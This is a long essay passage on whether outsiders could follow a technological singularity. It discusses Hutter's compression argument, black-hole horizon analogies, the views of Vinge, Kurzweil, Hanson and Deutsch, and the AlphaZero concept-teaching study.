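Hutter also gives an argument that does not depend on humans being slow. The insiders would have good reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory, and maximally compressed information looks the same as random noise. He suggests that a society of growing intelligence may therefore become "increasingly indistinguishable from noise when viewed from the outside".

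Compressing a message means rewriting it in fewer symbols from which the original can be recovered. For example, a hundred letters in the pattern ABABAB... compress to "AB fifty times". A string is incompressible if no description of it is shorter than the string. Most strings are incompressible or very nearly so, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Fewer than one in 500 binary strings of a given length have a description at least ten digits shorter. A record of a thousand fair coin tosses is therefore very unlikely to compress by much.

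Well-compressed data looks like a series of coin tosses, as a small example shows. Suppose a weather station reports sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, and rain and snow on an eighth each, with no pattern from one day to the next. A clerk could write 00 for sun, 01 for cloud, 10 for rain and 11 for snow. This uses two digits a day, and more than two-thirds of the digits are zeros, so a stranger could tell that they were not random. A better code is 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. It uses only 1¾ digits a day on average, and zeros and ones come up equally often in no particular order. Sun, sun, cloud and rain become 0010110. Any pattern left in the stream could be used to shorten it further, so a stream that cannot be shortened has no patterns left.

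Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended this result to light and radio. They asked how to send the most information with a fixed amount of energy. Information has the same formula as entropy in physics, and radiation has the most entropy for its energy when it has the spectrum of a black body, an ideal hot object that absorbs all the light that falls on it. The most efficient signal therefore looks exactly like heat to a receiver who does not know the code. If the signal had any regularity that such a receiver could detect, the sender could have encoded it more efficiently. They called this a thought experiment because it sets a limit on efficiency without showing how to reach it.

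Both results assume that the receiver does not know the code. The clerk's digits look random to the stranger, but anyone with the four-line table can read them. If the insiders handed over a decoder, their compression would hide nothing. The decoded records might still be too long or too deep for a human reader, but the obstacle would then be speed or quality of mind rather than compression.

Insiders might also not compress to the limit. Discussing messages from other civilisations, Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, replied to Lachmann and colleagues that the ideal signal looks like heat only if nothing is lost on the way. Real senders would avoid frequencies that interstellar gas absorbs, leaving sharp-edged gaps in the spectrum. They would also gain very little from spreading a signal across the whole black-body spectrum,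 unless the signal was extremely strong.

Hippke and Forgan add that perfect black-body radiation would be suspicious. Almost every luminous object in the sky departs from it, because elements in stars absorb light at particular frequencies. They cite a search of 789,593 stellar spectra that found only 17 stars resembling a perfect black body to within about 1%. An outsider who measured a perfect black-body spectrum could not read the message but would have good reason to suspect that someone had sent it.

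Insiders who wanted outsiders to notice them could make themselves much easier to detect. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) describes how a sender can compress a signal into a burst too short, or a frequency band too narrow, for any natural source to produce. The paper also notes that this helps much less with eavesdropping, because the transmissions people send one another are compressed in many different ways.

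A receiver may even be able to recover part of a message without knowing the code. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) presents a method that tries many possible encoding schemes to work out the shape in which the sender arranged the data. One test used the Arecibo message, a string of 1,679 binary digits that astronomers broadcast in 1974 and that forms a picture when set out in 73 rows of 23. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that the method correctly inferred the two-dimensional form with no prior knowledge of the content. According to *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024), the signal must be compressible, so the sender must leave some regularity in it. A receiver who has found the grid still has to work out what the picture means.

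Compression also hides only what is in the data. A computer that processes symbols that look perfectly random still needs electricity and cooling, and if its occupants design a vaccine or a bridge, outsiders can see whether it works. Hutter's argument is therefore strongest when outsiders have to eavesdrop on insiders who have no interest in them, and much weaker when insiders cooperate or act on the outside world.

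Hutter adds that if a society produced too much information, the information might "collapse", because a library that contains every possible book contains no information. The idea comes from Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel". A library of all three-letter books would hold 17,576 volumes, from AAA to ZZZ, but the phrase "every combination of three letters" describes the whole library. The information lies in the choice of a book, since specifying one takes as much information as spelling out its three letters.

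The comparison with a society is weak because intelligent beings select what they write. A scientific journal is useful because its editors do not print every possible sentence. The insiders' records would lose their content in this way only if they included almost everything that could be said, true or false. More text could well make the important parts harder for outsiders to find without an index or a guide, but the information would still be there.

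### If human intelligence is near the limit

Hutter himself describes a case in which outsiders could understand. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and a machine that played a billion times as fast would play no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but working it out would take more computing than anyone can do. Intelligence might have an upper limit too. In the formal theory Hutter helped develop, an agent's intelligence is a number between zero and one that measures how well it can be expected to achieve goals across all possible environments. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest score. No real computer can run it, but better and better machines could approach it.

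Near such a limit, minds could differ only in their speed and in the information they had. If humans were not far below it, outsiders could record the inner world, play it back in slow motion and understand it, for as long as their recording equipment could keep up. Hutter says the singularity might then be more interesting for outsiders than for insiders, who might notice no speedup.

He thinks it unlikely that humans are near the limit, but cannot rule it out. Behaviour that people called irrational has sometimes turned out to serve its actual goal well, so humans may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. But he points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and that the difference is not just speed. He sees no good argument that the series should end with us. Vinge relied on the same uncertain comparison between species.

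### Foragers and farmers

In *Hutter on Singularity* (2012), Hanson called Hutter's article the best published response to Chalmers apart from his own, but disagreed about how well outsiders could understand change on the inside. Foragers once lived outside farming societies, and farmers outside industrial cities. In both cases change was faster on the inside, and outsiders found it harder to understand as it sped up. But Hanson saw "no sharp boundary when understanding became 'impossible.'" He expected a new, faster economy to become gradually harder to understand in the same way.

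The precedent is good evidence that a faster society need not cut itself off from its neighbours, but weaker evidence about faster minds. Farmers did not think or speak faster than foragers, so a forager who learned the language could talk with them normally, and one who moved to a farm could become a farmer. Outsiders could not talk normally with faster software minds unless they became insiders themselves.

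Change would also be faster relative to a human life. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and might double every month or every week after the arrival of superhuman machines. Over 60 years, a farmer living beside an industrial economy would have seen it double four times, while someone living beside an economy that doubled every month would see it double 720 times.

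Hanson may still be right that there would be no sharp boundary. Each step in the schedule is a doubling, no larger than the one before, so understanding could fade gradually. But for outsiders the doublings would come faster and faster, and the change could easily seem sudden. The speed ratio is only 8 after three and a half years, and it passes 1,000 within the next six months.

### Many agents are not one fast mind

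AI systems can already do large amounts of work in very little time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years' work for one agent. A single agent would have had to run 10,000 times as fast to do as much in the same time, which would take more than thirteen doublings in the schedule above.

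Adding workers is not equivalent to speeding up one mind, however, because some steps must be done in order. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of a task must be done in sequence, N workers can speed it up by at most 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). If 5% of a task is sequential, 10,000 workers can finish it only about twenty times as fast as one worker, and adding a million more would hardly help. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast would do the whole task 10,000 times as fast, including the sequential steps.

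Hutter makes the same distinction from the inside. If extra computing power only adds more minds, no individual speeds up and each mind's intelligence stays bounded. The society may still make more inventions per year, and it might even count as a more intelligent being in its own right, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part. Chalmers illustrates how powerful speed and numbers could be together by imagining a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks this being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Yet historians can read the records of the real Manhattan Project, so a being that did the same work in the same way would leave records that people could understand.

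Parallel work is hard for outsiders to follow because human attention is limited. Zheng and Meister observe that people can follow only one conversation in a crowded room, though their ears pick up many, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. One person could not follow 10,000 agents at once, but 10,000 people could each follow one, at least if the agents wrote no faster than people read. Much of the writing would concern failed attempts that nobody would need to study. The agents ended with a proof that a computer could check and that outsiders can examine at their own pace. No line of reasoning in those 88 hours could be longer than 88 hours of work at an agent's normal speed. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast for the same period could have produced a single argument containing a hundred years of work at that normal speed, and a reader would have to understand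 the steps that the last one depended on before understanding the last one.

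## The black-hole comparison, and whether the horizon belongs to the observer

Hutter thought an inward explosion might come to look like a black hole seen from a safe distance. Writers have compared the singularity to a black hole since Vinge's 1983 column, but they have not all had the same part of the black hole in mind.

### What a black hole hides

A black hole is a region whose gravity lets nothing out, not even light. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, whatever falls into the simplest kind, one without spin or electric charge, ends at a central point of infinite density called the singularity. Most physicists take the infinity to mean that the theory fails there. The event horizon, further out, is the boundary from within which no signal can reach the outside. It is not a physical surface. For the simplest kind of hole, its radius r_s depends only on the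 mass. UNLV's *Chapter 12*, a set of astronomy course notes, gives a radius of 3 kilometres for a hole as heavy as the Sun, and proportionally more for heavier ones.

Gravity also slows clocks. To a distant observer, a clock hovering at radius r runs at √(1 − r_s/r) of its normal rate. At twice r_s the factor is about 0.71, so the clock loses seven hours a day. The clock runs at about a tenth of its normal rate at 1.01 r_s and about a hundredth at 1.0001 r_s. The factor reaches zero at the horizon, where nothing can hover.

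An astronaut falling freely into a black hole crosses the horizon in a finite time by her own clock. If the hole is large enough, she feels nothing unusual as she crosses. Near a small one, the difference in gravity between her head and her feet would tear her apart before she reached the horizon. If she flashes a lamp once a second, distant watchers receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and they never receive any that she sends after crossing. To them, she appears to slow down and fade without ever reaching the horizon.

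The light fades quickly. For a hole of one solar mass, the redshift (the stretching of light to longer wavelengths) grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 microseconds, according to *The Physics of Black Holes and Their Environments* (2025). A similar formula for brightness, in lecture notes from the University of Maryland, gives a time scale of 26 microseconds, so the light weakens by a factor of about 10¹⁷ within a thousandth of a second. Both time scales are proportional to the mass, so they are between one and two minutes for a hole of four million solar masses, like the one at the centre of our galaxy.

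Yoshino, Takahashi and Nakao (2019), in *How does a collapsing star look?*, calculated what a telescope would record as a star collapsed. They found that most of the late light circles close to the black hole before escaping and, in their example, typically arrives at about 70% of its original frequency. The star disappears because its photons arrive more and more rarely, not because its light becomes too red to detect.

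### The centre or the horizon

Vinge's 1983 column compared the technological singularity to the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models fail for everyone, including anyone who has fallen in. This fits his later definition, under which our old models must be discarded. At the horizon, general relativity still works, and outsiders lack only signals from inside. If the technological singularity is like the centre, nobody has a theory of it, but if it is like the horizon, a good theory may exist even though outsiders cannot watch what happens.

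Later writers have mostly meant the horizon, whichever word they used. Kevin Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) applies the word "singularity" to a black hole's horizon, describing it as a threshold beyond which nobody can know the future of an object that passes it. A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, distinguishes the singularity from the horizon and proposes "event horizon" as the better name for what Kurzweil has in mind, since nothing in it becomes infinite.

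Kurzweil had already made the same choice in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He compared the historical Singularity with the event horizon because he expected computing power to become vast but remain finite, with a ceiling of about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for the whole universe. He then used the comparison to argue against the idea of an opaque wall. Nobody has been inside a black hole, yet physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside by reasoning, and Kurzweil held that people can reason past the technological horizon in the same way. He did ask, however, how brains limited to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations per second could imagine what a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ would think and do.

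Kurzweil's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the horizon comparison that we can know nothing. But physicists can reason past a horizon only because the same equations hold on both sides of it, so his argument depends on laws that hold both before and after superhuman minds arrive. The laws of physics presumably would. Regularities in economics or psychology are less certain to, and those are among the models Vinge expected us to discard. The physicists' reasoning also stops at the centre of the black hole, which is the part Vinge chose for his comparison.

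Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called seeing past the horizon difficult rather than impossible, because some information may get out of a black hole. Stephen Hawking showed that black holes should emit a faint glow, and many physicists now think that this radiation carries a scrambled record of what fell in. In practice, an observer could not read that record. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the space around it, and its radiation would look like ordinary heat. An outsider would be in much the same position with Hutter's compressed society, where the information might all be present but in a form that nobody outside could read.

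### Time runs the other way

Hutter himself pointed out that the effect on time is the reverse of what happens at a black hole. The doubling schedule described earlier shows the difference.

| | Time by the traveller's or insider's own clock | Time by the outsiders' clock |
|---|---|---|
| An astronaut falls to the horizon | finite | endless |
| An insider lives through all the doublings | endless | four years |

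Real insiders would reach some physical limit before the end of the schedule, but they would still fit a long subjective future into a short outside time. If they could see out, they would see our world slow towards a halt. At a speed ratio of a million, a cup would take more than four subjective days to fall from a table to the floor. Light would travel only 300 metres in a subjective second, which is slower than sound in air. Outsiders would also seem slower but, as Hutter notes, no less intelligent.

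Because of this reversal, Hutter's outsiders receive too many signals, unlike the astronaut's watchers, who receive too few. If an insider flashed a lamp once per subjective second, outsiders would receive a thousand flashes a second at a speed ratio of a thousand. An excess of signals is usually easier to handle than a lack of them, because outsiders can record the signals, sample them or ask for a summary, none of which is possible when no signal arrives.

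In terms of clock rates, the outsiders resemble a person close to the hole. Someone hovering at 1.01 r_s ages one year while her distant friends age ten. Their broadcasts reach her at ten times normal speed, and if she plays them back at normal speed, she falls steadily further behind. This is much like the growing backlog in Hutter's account, but no horizon separates her from her friends.

The extreme case of this idea occurs in certain solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, where a computer can run for ever and still send its result to an observer who has waited only a finite time. These solutions correspond to black holes that last for ever and have a second, inner horizon. The computer stays outside and the observer goes in. Nobody expects to build this, but it is the closest match in relativity to a process that experiences an endless future while only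 a few years pass outside, and the observer can still receive the computer's messages.

### Messages, returns and the place of the boundary

Two features of the black hole do carry over to a technological singularity. Outsiders receive fewer and fewer usable signals, although for the opposite reason, and those who cross the horizon notice nothing as they cross. The second similarity is more instructive, because knowing that an astronaut can pass a horizon without noticing makes it easy to accept Moravec's remark to Vinge that the transition would be smooth for those taking part.

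Other features of a black hole do not carry over. Nobody inside one can send a message out, because it would have to travel faster than light, but insiders in a technological singularity could choose to send one. If they fell silent, or if outsiders could not understand their messages, the cause would be the insiders' motives or the limits of human understanding.

Outsiders can enter either a black hole or a technological singularity, but they can never return from a black hole or report what they found there. A person who became a software mind could later run at human speed again and describe the experience to friends. The old dispute over Vinge's goldfish is about how much of that experience words could convey, but no law of nature prevents the person from trying.

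The boundary of a technological singularity is also much vaguer than a black hole's horizon. Anyone who knows a black hole's mass, charge and spin can calculate where its horizon lies, and observers at rest around it agree on the answer. No formula locates the singularity's boundary, which would depend on the outsider, what aids that person had, and whether they were trying to keep pace with the process, converse with it, understand it or predict it.

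This vagueness makes it hard to assess claims that we have crossed the boundary. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's post was more careful, describing researchers' use of AI tools as only a "larval version" of self-improvement. In relativity, no measurement that ends after a finite time can establish that an observer has crossed an event horizon, because the horizon's position depends on what light will do in the whole of the future. Altman's claim also depends on the future, because it forecasts that the process will now continue to the end.

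Hutter discussed the same question in 2012. He thought a singularity might already be unavoidable, but that it was hard to say whether we had passed the point of no return, because the answer depends partly on how much free will we attribute to people and societies. He compared our situation to a spaceship that is near a black hole's horizon and could escape in principle, but lacks the engines to do it.

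At a black hole, the limit of sight and the point of no return are the same surface, because both depend on the speed of light. In human affairs, one can exist without the other. Anyone might be able to switch off a sealed computer hall without seeing what happened inside it, and a race between companies might be impossible to stop even though it took place in full view. So even if Altman was right about the point of no return, that would not mean outsiders had lost sight of anything.

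### What would stay measurable

After a star collapses into a black hole, the space around it settles into a form that depends only on mass, electric charge and spin. Physicists call this the no-hair theorem, where "hair" means any other detail. A black hole made from a library and one made from gravel would be indistinguishable from outside if they had the same mass, charge and spin. Yoshino and colleagues think astronomers could observe the approach to this simple form, whereas nobody outside ever sees a horizon form.

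The three quantities stay measurable because nature conserves them and because they affect distant objects. The hole's mass pulls on a planet wherever inside the hole that mass lies. A society of software minds would be similar. Its computers have mass, and the energy that enters them must either stay there or leave, mostly as heat. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. From a heat output of one megawatt, an outsider could work out that the machines erase at most about 3 × 10²⁶ bits a second. This doesn't limit operations that erase nothing, and an outsider couldn't reliably tell from the heat alone whether the society was at peace or at war.

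A black hole's mass, charge and spin determine everything it will do to its surroundings, as long as nothing else falls in. Astronomers can therefore predict the orbit of a star around it for many years ahead without knowing anything about its interior. Outsiders could not predict what a society will do next from so few measurements. Its mass and power consumption might stay the same for a year, right up to the day before it began to take over the surrounding matter.

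A black hole is thus completely hidden, yet highly predictable from outside. So the fact that outsiders could not see into a technological singularity is not enough to show that they could not predict it. A good further reason would be that the insiders can act on the outside world in many ways, and choose among them based on thoughts nobody outside can observe.

### A world that speeds up evenly

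Hutter first considers life inside a virtual world with fixed computing power. Its inhabitants can copy objects with almost no effort but cannot build themselves faster computers. They have fashions, art and inventions as we do. If they know the program that runs their world, they don't need to search for its fundamental laws. Hutter thinks such a society might go through sudden changes or collapses, but that an intelligence explosion is implausible without more computing power, even if the inhabitants find better algorithms.

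If computing power grows and all of it goes into running the whole world faster, minds and surroundings alike, no one inside would notice. When a kettle boils twice as fast and the person waiting for it thinks twice as fast, the wait feels as long as before. The inhabitants could detect the change only by looking outside, where clocks and people would appear to slow down.

An uneven speedup would be obvious. Hutter considers a case where only the surroundings speed up, so a mind receives more information for each decision but has less time to reason about it, as if slow colleagues had suddenly begun to answer at once. When only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think but waits longer for new information. A real inner world would have a mixture of speeds, so most insiders would probably notice something, though it might seem to them like a series of ordinary changes at work.

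Considering the even case, Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if the insiders feel nothing and the outsiders see only noise. For speed, the answer is surely yes. Two clocks, one inside and one outside, would show different times whether or not anyone compared them, just as an astronaut who returned from 1.01 r_s would have aged less than her friends.

For intelligence, the answer depends on how the extra computing power was used. Running a world faster does not by itself make anyone in it more intelligent. If the minds also improved, they would score higher on Hutter's formal measure, even if nobody noticed. Insiders could also check by restarting an old copy of one of themselves and giving it problems they now found easy. An explosion could therefore go unnoticed, but it is harder to see how insiders who kept such copies could be unable to detect it.

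Some people have suggested that an unnoticed singularity of this kind has already happened. In the September 1998 email discussion, Vinge included a singularity that is "not recognizable" among his scenarios. He also recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference who thought the gentlest version had happened centuries ago. In the same discussion, Sullivan argued that companies already produce things no one person can understand, such as a Boeing 747. He imagined people dissolving into a "soup of thinking abilities" that no novelist could write about, while an economist recorded only a modest rise in output. Whether observers report a singularity can depend on what they measure.

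### A horizon that recedes

If insiders notice no break, perhaps the break has no particular location. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position". He thought that most people were already unable to follow the development of their own civilisation, but that research groups might come to understand and predict it better than anyone had before.

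Michael Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, extended the idea by describing the singularity as the horizon of a person's vision of the future. As technology advances, the incomprehensible part of the curve seems to come closer, but people who advance with it can see further. Lorrey expected the two effects to cancel. Such people would always think of themselves as human and place the superhuman ahead of them, so the singularity would stay in the future for ever. He thought internet users were already beyond the horizon of people who live without modern technology. That example is weaker than it seems, because those people could learn, like Mark Twain and unlike the goldfish in Vinge's comparison.

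Kelly reached a similar conclusion from the shape of growth curves. If a quantity doubles every year, its curve on a linear chart covering twenty years stays near the bottom for most of the way and then shoots up at the end. If we extend the chart by ten years, the old peak shrinks to about a thousandth of the new height, and the curve shoots up at year thirty instead. Someone in 1800 could have drawn such a chart and concluded that the singularity was imminent. Kelly called the singularity a mirage that moves along with us, and expected charts drawn in 3006 to show it as still near.

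He also thought that people inside such a transition cannot perceive it. He imagined a caveman who tries to tell his friends that they have begun to use language, but fails because they see nothing new in what they are doing. On this view, people recognise the break only after they have reached the new level.

Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but denied that its effects are. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million had the same curve but far greater consequences. This matters for outsiders because some thresholds depend on fixed human limits. A person who can take in 160 words a minute reaches that limit at the same point on the curve, however the chart is drawn.

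Kelly's argument about charts also applies only to growth whose doublings all take the same time. In the schedule described earlier, each doubling takes less time than the last, and for outsiders the series ends at four years wherever they draw the chart from. After two years, two remain, and after three, one remains. By the insiders' clock, however, every doubling takes two years, so their growth is exponential and the horizon never gets closer.

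### Why Vinge kept the word "singularity"

Three days after Lorrey's post, Vinge agreed with Lorrey that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He also saw an advantage in the word "horizon", since it implies that change continues. But he gave two reasons for preferring "singularity".

The first was the size of the change. To Vinge, "horizon" suggested past technological horizons, which the human mind had been naturally flexible enough to handle. He thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Enhanced participants might handle it easily, but he did not expect ordinary minds to be flexible enough.

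Vinge's second reason was that a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person, and he doubted that anyone would if the change was large or fast enough. One could call a child an enhanced embryo, but "horizon" seemed to him the wrong word for what lies between them. He was also thinking of computer systems whose parts merge and divide. If some of those parts had human powers or greater, he found it hard to describe the process as "us" moving along to better things.

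Chislenko had an answer to this second reason. He accepted that improving something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, and called this "death forward", but he proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. A process can pass through any number of stages, so on this view there is still a traveller. Whether that is a comfort or only a redefinition is a question for the philosophy of personal identity. The answer makes little difference to outsiders, who have to deal with the result whether or not it is still the person they knew.

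The first reason directly concerns outsiders, but it relies on the same comparison between species as Vinge's original claim, so it is open to the same doubt. If the change turned out to be smaller, "horizon" would be a good word for outsiders too.

### Whether the relative view refutes the claim

A horizon can depend on the observer and still hide things from them, as the horizon at sea does. Someone standing on a beach can see about 5 kilometres across the water, and someone on a cliff 100 metres high can see about 36. The horizon moves with the observer, so a sailor heading towards it never reaches it. Yet a low boat 20 kilometres out is invisible from the beach.

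Relativity also has horizons that depend on the observer. If a rocket accelerated forever at 1 g, the strength of Earth's gravity, messages sent from Earth more than about a year after launch would never reach it. Those messages are beyond a horizon that exists only for the traveller. If she turned off the engine, the horizon would vanish and the messages would start to catch up with her. While she accelerated, Earth would keep receiving her messages, at longer and longer intervals.

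Lorrey, Kelly and Altman describe what the change is like for people who advance with it. Altman expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable", and writes that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Hutter's outsider, by definition, does not advance. If a horizon recedes only because the observer improves, the process will eventually pass beyond the horizon of an observer who stays the same. Lorrey accepted this. He expected people who fell too many software generations behind to become obsolete in their work and culture, and he thought some civilisations would be incomprehensible to others. Altman, too, expects many people to go on living in much the same way while some decide to "plug in".

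The relative view refutes the idea of a fixed wall beyond which no mind could see. It also explains why participants may never notice a break. For outsiders, it mostly restates Vinge's claim in milder terms. It gives no reason to think that they could follow the process, but it also does not show that their horizon is close, or that it is equally distant for conversation, understanding and prediction. Someone on the beach who has lost sight of a ship can still telephone the captain, and may know from the timetable when it will reach port.

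## The case that humans could understand what they are told

Asking someone inside a singularity what is happening helps outsiders only if they understand the answer. In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, Hanson argued that outsiders would understand a good deal. He accepted that the next century would probably bring many new kinds of mind, including software copies of people that run fast and alter themselves, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

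### Why a goldfish fails

Hanson thought Vinge's comparison with goldfish relied on a single ranking of creatures by intelligence, in which no creature can understand one much higher up. He replied that intelligence has many dimensions, and that theories of language, logic and computation make one sharp distinction, between systems with a narrow range and general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results. Our ancestors became general in this sense when they acquired language, perhaps because life in large tribes required them to keep track of what others said and thought. Animals have impressive skills but can hardly abstract from their experience or tell one another about it.

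In Hanson's view, how well one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Since people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, he expected us to get good explanations even from minds far more capable than ours.

By analogy, a slow programmable computer with enough memory and time can run the same chess program as a fast one and will choose the same moves, while a calculator that only does arithmetic cannot play chess however much time it has. Hanson remarked that even some "really stupid" computer intelligences can take in almost anything that people explain in enough detail.

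The theory of computation gives some evidence against a second line above us, which we may be unable to see, just as creatures below the first line had no idea it existed. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have proposed many definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and the standard ones all cover the same set of problems. If superhuman minds are computers, a person with unlimited time and paper could work through any problem they can solve. A second line would have to concern something else, such as how much a mind can consider at once.

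Hanson therefore saw "no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond". Our vision just "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though new kinds of mind may thicken the fog somewhat. On this view, observers could make out the broad outlines of what lies ahead even when they couldn't make out the details. Hanson used the Tines in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, dog-like animals that form one mind per pack, to show what people can imagine with existing ideas about minds. Readers can follow the story even though no human has ever been a pack. This is only mild evidence, because a human invented the Tines. Limited foresight can also be as dangerous as none if it doesn't leave enough time to respond.

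Hanson also answered the worry that the future might be too complex for a person to understand. He wrote that individuals may have limits but humanity as a whole does not, since groups already understand things that no member does. He also suggested that the typical member of a future society might be simpler than a human, in which case a person could understand that society better than most of its members did.

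A group usually understands something by dividing it up. Engineers can design an airliner's wings and engines separately because they have agreed how the two will join. An explanation in which every part depends on every other is much harder to divide, and nobody knows whether insiders' explanations would be like that.

Vinge had only an intuition against Hanson's argument, but he also raised a possibility that the argument does not cover. People might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and instead take it for "just another force of nature". They could still study it, as they study the weather, but they would not think to ask it for an explanation.

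### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, goes further than Hanson's claim that we could understand much about superhuman minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can explain.

In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch rejects the suggestion that parts of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If we lack only speed and memory, he argues, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Deutsch also considers the possibility that we lack some quality of mind that no machine could supply. He replies that this would mean part of the world has no explanation,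 a claim he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

The reply about quality of mind is the weaker of the two. A thing could have an explanation that other minds can use and ours cannot, and still not be supernatural. Electricity has an explanation, though no chimpanzee will ever follow it. Deutsch would say that people, unlike chimpanzees, can explain things, and can do so without limit. But people differ greatly in what they can follow, which at least suggests that the ability comes in degrees.

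On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether every human can explain what the smartest humans can. Patel cited a survey that put 21–24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where, he said, people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch can answer that the survey measured what people had learned, which may be far less than they could learn. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure to understand on too little time, teaching or interest.

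Patel also doubted that people could easily extend the brain's memory and speed as far as they liked. A contributor to the *Universal Explainers* discussion argued that outside aids might not be enough. Pencil and paper helped Einstein because the important points went back into his brain, where he could reason further with them. Someone could build a star-sized computer and have proof that it was simulating a human in perfect detail, yet still not understand it in the usual sense.

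This objection also applies to Hanson's parallel with computers. The theory of computation implies that a patient person could carry out every step of an insider's reasoning. To understand what the insider is doing and why, the person also needs a summary short enough to hold in mind and accurate enough to reason with. Such summaries often exist. For example, temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough for most purposes. But some processes may not have one, just as most long strings of digits have no short description.

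### In principle and in time

Deutsch's claim allows for unlimited time, which people do not have. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would get through about 2.2 billion words. A universal explainer who never died could understand an explanation of ten billion words, but no actual person could finish reading it.

Working memory is a tighter limit. People can hold only a handful of new items in mind at once, so nobody can directly compare two arguments of a thousand steps each. Learners get round this by grouping items, as when a chess master sees a few familiar formations where a beginner sees many separate pieces. Teachers also find quicker ways to explain ideas, so students now learn in a year or two the calculus that mathematicians took generations to work out. However, learners still have to build each new idea from simpler ones, which takes time.

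If the subject keeps changing, an explanation may go out of date before outsiders can learn it. Suppose that an explanation takes outsiders L years to learn, and that insiders use what it describes for D years of their own time. If insiders run r times as fast as outsiders, the explanation will be out of date after D/r outside years, so outsiders can learn it in time only if L is less than D/r.

A doctorate might take four years, for example, and the method it teaches might stay in use for twenty. At normal human speed, a student who begins when the method is new has sixteen years to use it after graduating. At a speed ratio of 5, the method goes out of use on the day the student graduates. At a ratio of 1,000, it lasts about a week, so outsiders, though as able to understand as before, can learn in time only what somebody can teach them within a week.

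Much knowledge stays true or useful after the insiders have moved on to other things. A theorem remains true, and a vaccine keeps working. Outsiders could learn from the insiders for centuries and benefit greatly, while knowing less and less about what the insiders were currently doing. That growing ignorance would matter most to anyone trying to supervise or bargain with the insiders.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

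Chess and Go programs became far stronger than any human years ago, and people have been learning from them since. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

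Before it moves, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations. For each position, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a list of weights, v, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high as a rejected one at every step, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from the rejected one. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They kept the weights as sparse as possible so that each list would capture a single idea, and called each list a concept.

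They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did. About 18 in every 1,000 concepts passed both stages.

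The grandmasters therefore studied only concepts that another learner had already learned. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas, or ideas that applied to only one position, so the 97.6% does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the experiment cannot show how well people would have learned the rejected ones.

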